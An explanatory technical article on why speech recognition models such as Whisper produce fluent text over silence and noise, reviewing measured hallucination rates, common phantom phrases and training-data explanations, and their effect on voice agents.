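# Why speech-to-text models write words over silence and noise, and what this means for voice agents

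## How a transcriber turns sound into text

Automatic speech recognition, or speech-to-text, converts speech into written words. A transcriber is a model that does this. Captions, dictation, meeting notes and many voice agents depend on transcribers. A voice agent is a program that holds a spoken conversation with a user by phone or in an app. If nobody speaks in a recording, the correct transcript is empty, but many transcribers return fluent text anyway. A voice agent then treats that text as something the user said.

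In December 2024, WadeSong0121 described such a call in *I did not speak, but the model detected sound*, a post on the support forum of Vapi, a platform for building voice agents. The user said nothing and the room was nearly quiet, but a transcriber named Talkscriber returned a run of phrases like "Thank you". On another silent call a day later, a second transcriber, Gladia, also produced words. The developer's customers would hear the agent suddenly stop in the middle of a reply, and a "thank you" would appear in the transcript. Another Vapi user, s3e, reported in *Issue with Assistant Interrupting Speech* that their assistant stopped mid-speech to say something like "You're welcome." Nobody in that thread found the cause, though an invented "Thank you." would explain the reply.

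Some cases are less clear. Aman opened the thread *Built-in laptop mic causing incorrect Whisper transcriptions* on the forum of LiveKit, which makes software for voice agents. The transcriber, OpenAI's open model Whisper large-v3-turbo, turned small background noises into "Thank you", and a cough from someone nearby could make the agent end the call. Someone from LiveKit listened to one recording and thought a sneeze in it did sound like "Thank you", but the developers listened again and disagreed.

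### From sound to the first token

Whisper is an encoder-decoder model. One neural network, the encoder, turns audio into a numerical representation, and a second, the decoder, writes text from it. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the first Whisper models on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022).

Whisper's software resamples audio to 16,000 measurements per second, so three seconds of sound become 48,000 numbers. From these it computes a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each band of pitch at each moment. Every 10 milliseconds it takes a 25-millisecond window and records the energy in 80 bands on a logarithmic scale, which turns the three seconds into about 300 columns of 80 numbers. It does the same for a humming fan or silence, because nothing at this stage checks whether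 the audio contains speech.

The encoder halves the number of columns and passes them through a stack of Transformer layers, in which each position can use information from all the others. It outputs a list of vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds of audio. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, so it handles longer recordings in pieces.

The decoder's units are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks and a few special symbols. It writes one token at a time. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the step in one line:

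$$p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c)$$

Here *h* is the encoder's output, *c* is a short list of tokens that specify the decoder's task, and *y*<sub><*i*</sub> is the tokens the decoder has already written. The decoder computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding rule then picks a token, the decoder adds it to the text so far, and the cycle repeats. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token.

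Radford and colleagues call the decoder "an audio conditional language model". Like a language model for text, it continues a piece of writing, and what it writes next depends on both the audio and the text so far.

### The empty transcript as an output

The probabilities always add up to one, so the decoder has to output some item from its vocabulary. It can write nothing only if one of those items means "nothing."

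That item is the end token. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, explain why encoder-decoder models need one. A model that goes through the audio slice by slice is done when the slices run out, whereas an encoder-decoder model processes the whole stretch at once and needs some explicit signal that the text is complete. A transcript of *L* tokens is therefore a sequence of *L* + 1, with the end token last, and its probability given the audio *X* is a product:

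$$P(c_1,\dots,c_L,\text{end} \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{L+1} P(c_i \mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1}, X)$$

When *L* is zero, the only factor left is the probability of the end token at the first step. Greedy decoding therefore chooses between an empty transcript and any other text at that step alone. If a word scores higher than the end token there, it writes the word, and later steps only determine how the sentence continues.

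An example with made-up numbers shows how much that step matters. Over a faint hum, a decoder assigns a probability of 0.30 to the end token and 0.40 to "Thank", and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of other tokens. Greedy decoding picks "Thank". The decoder then assigns 0.90 to "you", 0.80 to the full stop and 0.95 to the end token. The transcript "Thank you." therefore has a probability of 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 0.27, which is less than the 0.30 for the empty transcript that greedy decoding has already passed over. Beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts and compares their total scores, could still recover the empty one. It would not help if "Thank" had started at 0.60, because "Thank you." would then have a probability of about 0.41.

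Whisper's default decoding rules forbid the end token at the first position, as *The Null Token Knows* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) points out in its study of how transcribers and translation models score the option of writing nothing. This ban doesn't fully explain why Whisper writes text over non-speech. When the researchers lifted it, the unmodified models wrote text for the same share of non-speech clips as before, because other tokens still scored higher than the end token.

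The other complication is that Whisper has a second way to return an empty result. Before writing any text, its decoder goes through preliminary tokens that give the language, the task (transcription or translation) and whether to write timestamps. Radford and colleagues trained it to put a special no-speech token in the language position when a window contains no speech. The probability of this token is Whisper's no-speech probability, which is separate from the end token's score. They found that it was not enough by itself, so their procedure for long recordings treats a window as silent only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the written tokens is below −1. A stock phrase can have too high an average to meet the second condition. The "Thank you." in the example averages about −0.32 per token, so Whisper would keep it however high the no-speech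 probability was.

### Models with a blank, and models built on language models

CTC models have no decoder that generates text. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves and colleagues, 2006) introduced the method. For each slice of the encoder's output, the model assigns a probability to every label, such as a letter, and to an extra symbol called the blank. A fixed rule turns the resulting row of symbols into text by merging identical neighbours and then deleting the blanks. Prabhavalkar and colleagues spell "see" over ten slices as s, blank, blank, e, e, blank, e, e, blank, blank, where the blank in the middle keeps the two e's apart. If every symbol in the row is a blank, the transcript is empty. Blanks are also common during speech, so a blank means that there is no new letter in that slice, not necessarily that nobody spoke. Borodin and colleagues therefore distinguish it from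 the end token. CTC also treats the slices as independent of one another given the encoder's output, so a stray letter in one slice does not make a particular letter more likely in the next, the way "Thank" makes "you" more likely in a model with a decoder.

Transducers restore some of that dependence. In the version that Graves (2012) set out in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, a second network reads the labels written so far, and the model combines its scores with those from the audio. At each slice the model can write several labels or none before a blank, which Graves describes as "output nothing", moves it on to the next slice. Like a CTC model, a transducer produces an empty transcript if it outputs only a blank at every slice, but any label it does write influences what follows. When searching for the best text, Graves divides each candidate's log-probability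 by its length, because otherwise short texts win too often. The formula as printed is undefined for an empty text.

Speech language models attach a speech encoder to a large language model, which serves as the decoder. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, a public comparison of transcribers, that these decoders have the same architecture as other Transformer decoders and also write token by token. Unlike those decoders, they are first trained on large amounts of text, after which they can work as language models without any audio. To output nothing, they produce the end token first, as Whisper's decoder does. Developers can have a speech language model transcribe the audio or answer it directly.

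The families are more alike than their names suggest. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a set of models for more than 1,600 languages, all built on one kind of speech encoder. Adding a single linear layer to the encoder gives a CTC model, and adding a Transformer decoder gives a model called LLM-ASR, which Srivastav and colleagues list under plain Transformer decoders. All the families are in current use. Among the open models on the leaderboard in March 2026, Srivastav and colleagues counted 32 with a Transformer decoder, 26 with CTC, 12 with a large language model and 8 transducers, with a few hybrids counted twice.

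### Cross-entropy and word error rate

Training adjusts a model's weights so that the correct transcript becomes more probable. For an encoder-decoder model the quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the product above:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L+1} \log P(c_i \mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1}, X)$$

Here *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>*L*</sub> are the tokens of the correct transcript. The sum has one term for each token, including the end token, so if the correct transcript is empty, only the end token's term remains. A model that gives the end token a probability of 0.30 at the first step then has a loss of 1.20, and raising that probability to 0.90 lowers the loss to 0.11. Only examples without speech train the model to give the end token a high probability at the first step, and Radford and colleagues kept only a sample of theirs. CTC models and transducers follow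 the same principle. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) defines the CTC loss as the negative log-probability of the correct labels, and Graves trains the transducer on the equivalent quantity. In both cases, the probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to spread it across the slices.

Researchers compare finished models by another number, the word error rate (WER):

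$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

*S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words in the smallest set of changes that turns a correct transcript of *N* words into the model's output. If a speaker says "please call me back tomorrow" (five words) and the model returns "please call him back tomorrow thank you", the output has one substitution and two insertions, so the WER is 3/5, or 60 percent. An empty output would have five deletions and a WER of 100 percent.

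WER gives the misheard "him" and the invented "thank" the same weight, which Borodin and colleagues criticize. WER is also undefined for recordings without speech, because the correct transcript has zero words and WER divides by that number. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) therefore measures directly whether the model emits any text.

Before computing WER, Srivastav and colleagues normalise the text by removing punctuation, capitalisation and filler words, so that differences in writing style don't affect the scores. This is reasonable for speech, but on non-speech audio it would turn an output of "um" into an empty transcript and hide the error.

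A good WER is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles silence. In March 2026, Cohere Transcribe, an encoder-decoder model from the AI company Cohere, had the lowest average WER on the leaderboard's main English test, at 5.42 percent. Whisper large-v3 had 7.44 percent. In its description of the model, Cohere warns that, like most encoder-decoder transcribers, it is "eager to transcribe, even non-speech sounds", and recommends putting a filter in front of it.

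### Two designs of voice agent

A voice agent can chain separate models together. OpenAI's *Voice agents* describes a chain in which a transcriber turns the user's audio into text, a language model works out a reply and calls any tools it needs, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. LiveKit's *turn detection and interruption handling* adds a voice activity detector (VAD), a small model that marks which stretches of audio contain speech, at the start of the pipeline. The usual way to detect the end of a turn, according to LiveKit's *Using a transformer to improve end of turn detection*, is to start a timer whenever the detector finds no speech. When the timer passes a limit set by the developer, the user's turn is over and the language model can respond. If the system concludes that the user is interrupting, the agent stops talking and gives up its turn.

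In the plain form of this chain, the language model receives only text, so it cannot distinguish a "Thank you." that the transcriber made up over a cough from one that the user said. The result is a false user turn, a message that the agent receives as the user's although the user said nothing. The chain does let a developer inspect or change the text before the language model runs, and OpenAI recommends it for that kind of control. The sample code in OpenAI's guide feeds the pipeline three seconds of zeros, which is digital silence, so the correct transcript is empty.

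The alternative is a single model that interprets the audio, decides what to do and speaks the answer, which OpenAI offers through its Realtime API. The reply doesn't have to pass through a transcript, so a sentence invented in a transcript need not affect it. The model must still either respond or stay silent when the audio may contain no speech. OpenAI's newer GPT-Live falls between the two designs. One model listens and speaks at the same time, and it hands reasoning and tool use to a separate backend, which can be a developer's existing text agent.

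## What counts as a hallucination on non-speech audio, and how often it happens

A hallucination is text in a transcript that corresponds to nothing anyone said in the audio, such as "Thank you" when Whisper transcribes a recording of a quiet room. Researchers define the term slightly differently, which partly explains why published rates for a single model, Whisper large-v3, range from about 12 percent of non-speech clips to all of them.

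### Mishearing, looping and sound labels

Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, define a hallucination as text that has no connection in sound or meaning to what the speaker said but is fluent enough to pass for a real transcript. Their examples come from audiobook recordings. In one hallucination, a sentence saying that a Captain Lake did not look like a London dandy was transcribed as a conversation between an Annabel and an Aunt Rachel. Transcribing "millimeter" as "miller made her" is only a phonetic error, because the wrong words still sound like the right ones.

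Word error rate (WER) gives every wrong word the same weight, so it doesn't separate hallucinations from other errors. Frieske and Shi trained one model on ordinary data and several others on data that also included recordings paired with the wrong sentences. One of the models trained on mismatched pairs had a WER of 6.99 percent on clean speech, slightly better than the ordinary model's 7.27 percent.

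Hallucinations are easier to tell from mishearings when the audio contains no speech, because there is no word to mishear. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) accept roughly the same definition in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, but find it hard to estimate whether a transcript is connected to the speech in sound or meaning, so they began with recordings in which nobody speaks. Any word transcribed from these recordings is a hallucination, whether it is a lone "the" over traffic noise or part of a fluent sentence.

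Looping means that a transcriber repeats text it has just written, as in "Welcome to the New York City City of New York City of New York", an example from Barański and colleagues. They count looping as a hallucination, while Frieske and Shi treat it as a separate kind of error. If a speaker said the phrase once, the definition above covers the extra copies, because they correspond to nothing in the audio. The disagreement hardly affects rates on non-speech audio, since a clip with forty copies of "thank you" counts once either way.

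A sound label such as "[applause]" describes the audio rather than transcribing speech. It is correct over real clapping, as in captions for deaf viewers. If the audio is silent, the label is wrong, but it still isn't invented speech. Before counting, Borodin and colleagues remove known labels, punctuation and digits, then treat any remaining letters as fabricated. They warn that the resulting rate depends on what they remove. For instance, the count would miss an invented phone number written in digits, which a voice agent might act on.

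Labels also appear without brackets. Barański and colleagues count "meow", one of the most common outputs they collected, as a hallucination. That seems right for voice agents, because the language model receives "meow" as the user's message, with nothing to mark it as a caption.

### A television, a song, an "um" and a cough

If a television is on while the user is silent and the transcriber writes down the newsreader's words, that is not a hallucination, because someone said them. If the newsreader is reading the weather and the transcriber writes "Thanks for watching", that is a hallucination, even though the audio is full of speech. The agent may still mistake correctly transcribed speech from a television or a second person nearby for a user turn. To avoid this, it has to work out who is speaking to it, and a transcriber that never hallucinated would not help.

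Sung lyrics count as speech because a person produced the words and a listener could write them down, so non-speech audio includes instrumental music but not songs. Sound collections seldom separate the two. Barański and colleagues set out to drop all music because the tags did not reliably distinguish instrumental tracks from vocal ones. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, kept 600 music clips and warns that some may contain singing. A hallucination rate on music can therefore count some correctly transcribed lyrics as hallucinations.

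If a model writes "um" when a fan was humming and nobody spoke, the "um" is a hallucination, even if a normaliser deletes it before scoring. It belongs in a verbatim transcript only if the user said it.

A cough contains no words, so transcribing one as "Thank you" is a hallucination, even if the two sound alike. The sneeze in the LiveKit thread is harder to classify because listeners disagreed about whether they heard the words. The definition assumes that listeners can agree on what someone said, so it is probably better to exclude clips where they can't.

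### Text on 40.3 percent of 301,317 clips

Barański and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They assembled 301,317 clips, of which 253,278 came from AudioSet, a collection of ten-second sounds from YouTube. Another 38,738 came from the smaller collections FSD50K, UrbanSound8K and MUSAN. They made the remaining 9,301, which were silence, white noise or pink noise lasting 0.1 to 30 seconds. They used the clips' tags to remove anything that might contain speech, human voices or singing.

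They ran Whisper large-v3 on every clip with the language set to English and the temperature at zero, which removes random choice from decoding, and left other settings at their defaults. They then normalised the text and discarded outputs containing only punctuation or symbols. After this, 121,378 clips (40.3 percent) still had outputs with letters or digits, and 9.1 percent of those outputs looped.

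The hallucination rate varied modestly with the type of sound. Across 8,272 ten-second AudioSet clips, it ranged from 31.4 percent for background environments to 48.9 percent for sounds with an ambiguous source. Animal sounds led to looping about twice as often as most other categories did.

Clip length made a larger difference. Barański and colleagues took 200 of their files and cut or joined them to fixed lengths:

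| Clip length | Clips with text | Share of that text among the 30 commonest outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 84.2% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 47.1% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 47.5% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 84.6% |

The hallucination rate is high at both ends and low in the middle, and stock phrases make up most of the output where the rate is high. The sound alone does not determine the text, since only 18 to 31 percent of the altered clips that produced text produced the same text as the original file.

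Whisper pads every input to 30 seconds, so a one-second clip reaches the encoder with 29 seconds of added silence. That may be part of why very short clips do badly, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a 30-second clip needs no padding and does worse.

The experiment shows that cutting the same sounds to a different length can change the hallucination rate several times over, but the table's rates for each length don't apply to audio in general. The 200 files were unusually prone to hallucination, with text on 70.5 percent of them before any cutting. Ten-second clips produced text 11.6 percent of the time here, but about 41 percent of the time in the AudioSet test (the average of its categories, weighted by their size).

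### How the same model reaches 99.97 percent

In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) tested the same model, Whisper large-v3, on UrbanSound8K. This dataset holds 8,732 clips of city sounds such as air conditioners and street music, none longer than four seconds. The model returned text for all but two or three of the clips, or 99.97 percent.

Later studies used the same collection or similar ones, and their results explain part of the gap. All rates below are for Whisper large-v3.

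| Study | Audio | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | any output | 99.97% |
| Shankar and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | any output | 98.00% |
| Shankar and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | text left after normalisation | 89.18% |
| Aparin and colleagues | UrbanSound8K, FSD50K and WHAM! combined | output that Whisper's own filter would keep | 86.88% |
| *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* | UrbanSound8K | output left after the no-speech filter | 76.08% |
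| *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* | ESC-50, everyday sounds | output left after the no-speech filter | 44.25% |
| Zolkepli | 1,168 clips from FSD50K | any output | 100% |
| Zolkepli | 1,168 clips from FSD50K | words | 89.9% |
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 clips, mostly AudioSet | letters or digits | 40.3% |

The counting rule is the easiest factor to isolate. In *AURA*, Shankar, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored the same outputs twice. The hallucination rate was 98.00 percent when they counted any output, even a lone full stop, and 89.18 percent when they counted only what survived Whisper's English normaliser. The rule mattered more on 42 clips of quiet room tone, where Zolkepli found some output on every clip but words on only 61.9 percent. That last figure is rough because each clip accounts for 2.4 percentage points. The lower figures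 are the relevant ones for a voice agent that ignores messages without a letter or digit.

The measured rate also depends on settings, especially Whisper's filter for silent windows, which discards text only if two conditions are both met. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) count a clip if at least one condition isn't met, since the filter would then keep its text. Even so, they report a rate of 86.88 percent on a mix of UrbanSound8K, FSD50K and the WHAM! background noise set. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* reports 76.08 percent on UrbanSound8K with the filter on. It describes rejecting text whenever the no-speech probability exceeds 0.6 and doesn't mention the second condition. A filter with only one condition would discard more text, but the two rates also come from different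 audio, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the second condition. Wang and colleagues don't describe a filter.

Neither of these is close to 40 percent, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from the audio. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* used the same settings on three datasets and found hallucination rates of 76.08 percent on UrbanSound8K, 44.25 percent on ESC-50 and 21.35 percent on 8,621 clips from FSD50K. Its table gives the same FSD50K figure for the much smaller Whisper small, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Large-v3 seems to do especially badly on UrbanSound8K, whose clips are short, and the length experiment suggests that short clips are a risk in themselves.

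Barański and colleagues did include UrbanSound8K. Their count of 8,733 files suggests that they kept nearly the whole collection, including street music, despite their rule against music. But it made up under 3 percent of their clips, so even if every one of them produced text, that could have moved the overall rate by only about two points. The 40.3 percent rate therefore mostly describes AudioSet, while the 99.97 percent rate describes short city sounds under the strictest possible count. Nobody seems to have varied the data, the length, the filter and the normaliser one at a time in a single experiment, so we can't say exactly how many points each contributes to the difference.

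A larger model does not hallucinate less often. On the mixed test set, Aparin and colleagues found a rate of 72.63 percent for Whisper small, compared with 86.88 percent for large-v3. Large-v3-turbo, the model in the LiveKit thread, wrote words for 80.7 percent of Zolkepli's FSD50K clips and 59.5 percent of the room-tone clips. These rates are slightly lower than large-v3's, but still too high for the model to be reliable.

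Other speech-to-text models hallucinate less often than Whisper in the few comparisons available. Wang and colleagues tested Whisper and a CTC model, Conformer-CTC-Large, on UrbanSound8K, and the CTC model returned text for 13.52 percent of the clips. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports rates between 25 and 30 percent for three newer systems, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR, on its own set of noise recordings.

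### Recordings in which people do speak

All these tests use clips chosen because they contain no speech. Most recordings that people transcribe do contain speech, and the rates on those are far lower. Zolkepli ran large-v3 over 8,000 clips from each of several collections and looked for two signs of hallucination: a token repeated six or more times in a row, or words where a voice activity detector found no speech. At least one sign appeared in 54.70 percent of clips from AudioSet, 2.94 percent from recordings of meetings, and 0.41 percent from GigaSpeech, which consists of podcasts and YouTube audio cut closely around the speech. Because AudioSet also comes from YouTube, its much higher rate suggests that cutting the audio around the speech removes most of the material that causes hallucinations.

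The same search found 4,421 clips of real audio without speech, and large-v3 wrote words for nearly all of them. That result should not be quoted as a general hallucination rate, because the set includes only clips on which a model had failed.

The best-known study of hallucination in actual speech, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), is older and tested OpenAI's Whisper service, which has since changed. In April and May 2023, the researchers sent the service recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group who don't. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Participants retold fairy tales, described pictures and talked about their lives. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of roughly one sentence each, averaging ten seconds.

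To find hallucinations, Koenecke and colleagues ran each segment through the service twice, days or weeks apart. They kept the segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than what the person had said, then checked them by hand. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added text about softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the second added text about sticks dipped in egg wash. Both also had "take" instead of "pick", an ordinary mishearing.

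Koenecke and colleagues confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4 percent. Across both runs, 312 transcripts contained hallucinations, about 1.2 percent of the total. They judged 38 percent of the 312 explicitly harmful. The invented text involved violence, sexual content or stereotypes in 19 percent of the 312, included made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13 percent, and imitated a broadcaster or pointed to a website in 8 percent, with some transcripts in more than one category. For example, the service correctly transcribed a sentence about calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, then added a line about a "blood-soaked stroller".

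Hallucinations occurred in 1.7 percent of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent of segments from the control group. When Koenecke and colleagues compared only speakers matched for age, education and other traits, the gap was slightly wider, at 1.8 against 1.1 percent. They suspected that pauses were a cause, and a detector found no voice in 41 percent of the audio from speakers with aphasia, against 15 percent for the controls. In a statistical model that took speakers' traits into account, hallucinations were more likely when a larger share of the audio was voiceless and when there were more words. But the difference within each group was small. For speakers with aphasia, segments with hallucinations were 42.4 percent voiceless on average, and those without were 40.6 percent. Pauses probably contribute to hallucinations, but on this evidence they don't explain most cases.

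The method also undercounts hallucinations, as Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge. It catches only text that changes from one run to the next, so it would miss a "thank you" that the service added both times. Stock phrases like this dominate the output on non-speech audio.

"Careless Whisper" reports that when the 187 segments were run again in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations. It attributes the drop to an update to Whisper in late November. The study is therefore evidence about the service in the spring of 2023, and its figure of about 1 percent should not be applied to later versions or other audio. The same segments produced no comparable hallucinations in services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and the paper concludes that the problem was specific to OpenAI at that time. The comparison gives only limited support for that conclusion, because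 the segments were selected for Whisper's failures and another system might fail on different ones.

### The phrases that keep coming back

The invented text is remarkably repetitive. Two phrases account for about 35 percent of everything that Barański and colleagues collected, and ten account for half:

| Output | Share of hallucinations |
|---|---|
| thank you | 24.76% |
| thanks for watching | 10.32% |
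| so | 3.80% |
| thank you for watching | 2.58% |
| the | 2.50% |
| you | 2.24% |
| oh | 1.83% |
| okay | 0.94% |
| i'm sorry | 0.77% |
| oh my god | 0.69% |

"Bye", "uh", "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" and "subtitles by the Amara.org community" are further down the list, each at around half a percent. Only 1,270 of the 41,231 different outputs appeared more than once, and some of those that appeared once were obscene.

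The mix of outputs was different on UrbanSound8K. Wang and colleagues found that large-v3 wrote "so" for 55.2 percent of the clips, and that 8.5 percent of its outputs were longer than five tokens. A single filler word therefore accounts for more than half of the 99.97 percent hallucination rate. Such a word might go unnoticed in captions, but on a phone call, an "okay" or "bye" transcribed from a silent user could be worse than a long invented sentence, because a short answer is plausible after an agent's question.

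Similar phrases appear in other languages. Healy's *The Sound of Silence* quotes a bug report saying that, in Arabic, complete silence is always transcribed as "Translation by Nancy Qunqar", a subtitler's credit. In German, users got a 2017 subtitle credit for the broadcaster ZDF, or "Vielen Dank" ("Thank you very much"). A Romanian user saw transcripts end with a reminder to like and subscribe. These are individual reports and don't show how often such phrases appear.

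Zolkepli merged four public sources into a list of 40,891 such phrases in 100 languages, among them the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching". That number overstates the variety, because 35,594 of the 39,476 entries that Zolkepli considered turning into training audio had appeared only once, and many of those were fragments rather than phrases. The phrases that recur across languages are mostly ones people write at the end of a video. A commenter whom Healy quotes inferred that Whisper had learned from subtitles whose credits run over music, applause or silence.

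## Why training makes text more likely than an empty transcript

Phrases like "thanks for watching" suggest that some of Whisper's training transcripts were wrong. But a transcriber could also learn to invent text from correct transcripts, if almost none of them were empty. That argument has four premises:

1. Nearly all training clips have text as their transcript.
2. A model trained with cross-entropy learns how often each output goes with a given kind of sound, so it gives a low probability to an empty transcript if those are rare in training.
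3. Live audio contains non-speech far more often than the training clips do.
4. Decoding picks the most probable token and applies no extra penalty for inventing text.

If all four conditions hold, a transcriber will write words for doubtful sounds, even though those sounds are nearly always non-speech in live use. Borodin and colleagues call this mismatch between training and live use a prior shift, and treat it as a possible explanation that has not been established.

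Training clips nearly always have text because developers look for audio that comes with a transcript. Radford and colleagues collected such audio from the internet, and Cohere (2026) trained its transcriber on 500,000 hours of audio-transcript pairs. Cohere also mixed background noise into its training audio, at levels up to the power of the speech. This should help a model follow a speaker in a noisy room, but it also pairs a lot of noise with words, so noise becomes weaker evidence that the transcript should be empty.

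The third premise is plausible, but nobody seems to have published the share of non-speech in live audio from deployed voice agents. A user on a call is silent while the agent talks, so a transcriber that receives the user's whole channel gets long stretches without speech, though one behind a voice activity detector gets fewer.

### Cross-entropy has no preference for text

Take a group of clips that the model can't tell apart, and suppose that a fraction *q* of them have an empty transcript. If the model gives the end token a probability of *p* at the first step, the part of its average loss that depends on *p* is

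$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The average cross-entropy loss is lowest when *p*, the probability the model gives to an empty transcript, equals *q*, the share of training clips with empty transcripts. The best value for *p* is 1 percent if 1 percent of the clips are empty, and 90 percent if 90 percent are. A model trained only on silence with empty transcripts would learn to return nothing every time. Cross-entropy therefore doesn't penalise empty transcripts in themselves, and the bias toward text comes from applying it to data in which they are rare.

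*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about language models. It considers all the responses to which a model assigns more than a certain probability. If their total probability differs from their share of the training data, scaling their probabilities up or down together by some factor would lower the loss. A model trained to a minimum of the loss should therefore have no such gap, and in this limited sense it is calibrated.

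Training pushes *p* toward the value calculated above, but a particular model may not have reached it. Borodin and colleagues cite earlier work that found translation models poorly calibrated, especially for the end token.

Averaging the loss over all tokens can further slow the model in learning to return an empty transcript. An empty clip contributes one token, while a clip with speech contributes about forty, so empty clips supply only about 2 percent of the training signal even when they make up half of the clips. Borodin and colleagues found that after 400 steps of such training, the end token's loss on non-speech had fallen only from 7.3 to 6.4, which corresponds to a rise in probability from about 0.07 to 0.17 percent.

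Averaging over tokens doesn't change the best value of *p*, because the first word of a spoken clip and the end token of an empty clip each count as one token. The researchers' remedy is to average within each clip first and then across clips, so the first word of a forty-token transcript has a fortieth of the weight of an empty clip's end token. For an even mix of empty clips and spoken clips of that length that sound alike, this raises the best *p* from 50 percent to about 98 percent.

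### A worked example

In a made-up example, a model is trained on 10,000 clips, of which 9,900 contain speech and 100 contain no speech and have an empty transcript. The same faint hum is the only audible sound in 50 of the non-speech clips and in 99 of the speech clips, where the speaker is too quiet to make out. The hum is 50 times as likely in a non-speech clip (50 percent) as in a speech clip (1 percent). But only 50 of the 149 clips with this hum have an empty transcript, so a calibrated model gives "empty" a probability of 34 percent.

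Now suppose that 60 percent of the clips have no speech when the model is in use. Of 10,000 clips, 3,000 of the 6,000 without speech have this hum, as do 40 of the 4,000 with speech. The correct probability of "empty" for a clip with this hum is now 3,000 out of 3,040, or 99 percent. The model still assigns 34 percent because the hum sounds the same.

The same calculation is simpler in log-odds, where the logit of a probability π is log(π/(1 − π)):

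$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{empty}\mid x)=\log\frac{P(x\mid\text{non-speech})}{P(x\mid\text{speech})}+\operatorname{logit}(\pi)$$

*x* is the sound and π is the share of non-speech clips. The first term is log 50, or 3.9, in both settings. The second is −4.6 when π is 1 percent and 0.4 when it is 60 percent, a difference of 5.0. If nothing else differed between training and use, adding 5.0 to the end token's logit would correct the model exactly.

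Borodin and colleagues derive this correction by assuming that the model is calibrated and that speech and non-speech each sound the same in training as in use. The second assumption is doubtful for a model trained on web videos and used on phone calls.

### When one word beats the end token

In the example, the end token has a probability of 34 percent and text has the other 66 percent, but greedy decoding compares the end token only with the most probable word. If "Thank" has 20 percent, "So" has 10 percent and thousands of other openings share the remaining 36 percent, it picks the end token and the transcript is empty.

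Text beats an empty transcript at the first step only if a single opening, such as "Thank", has a probability above 34 percent, which is over half of all the probability that goes to text. That is hard to reach because people start sentences in many different ways, and the probability is split among those openings.

The outcome also depends on how strongly the sound indicates that no one is speaking. If the hum were only 5 times more likely without speech than with it, "empty" would have a probability of 4.8 percent, and a moderately common opening word could be more probable. If the hum were 500 times more likely without speech, "empty" would have a probability of 83 percent, and no word could be more probable.

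Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, regardless of how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a developer must choose between text and silence for the hum, and considers an invented sentence twice as bad as a missed one. The expected harm is 2 × 0.336 = 0.67 for writing text and 1 × 0.664 = 0.66 for staying silent. The empty transcript is therefore slightly better, even though its probability is only 34 percent.

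So the base-rate argument predicts invented text over ambiguous sounds and empty transcripts over obvious silence. Whisper doesn't fit this very well. Borodin and colleagues tested 40 clips of artificial silence containing only a trace of random noise. Whisper tiny, base and small wrote words for all 40 clips, large-v3 for a quarter of them, and medium for none. It is hard to see how speech could be hidden in those clips, so something else must cause at least the smaller models to write text.

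### How Whisper's training data treated silence

Whisper's training data did include audio without speech. Radford and colleagues cut their recordings into 30-second segments and paired each with its part of the transcript. They kept only a sample of the segments without speech, which made these even rarer than in the collected audio. Borodin and colleagues treat their share of the training data as unknown, so the 1 percent in the example is not an estimate for Whisper.

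The format of the training examples may matter more than the share of them that contain no speech. In examples without speech, Whisper's no-speech token takes the place of the language token. But if a developer sets the language to English, the software puts the English token there, and the decoder continues from an opening that almost always preceded speech in training.

At the first text position, the probability the model gives an empty transcript therefore depends on how often training transcripts were empty *after a language token*. That rate could be close to zero even if silent segments were fairly common overall. This is an inference from the format that Radford and colleagues describe, and they didn't test it. It would explain why a model can produce a useful no-speech probability and still give the end token a very low score on the same clip.

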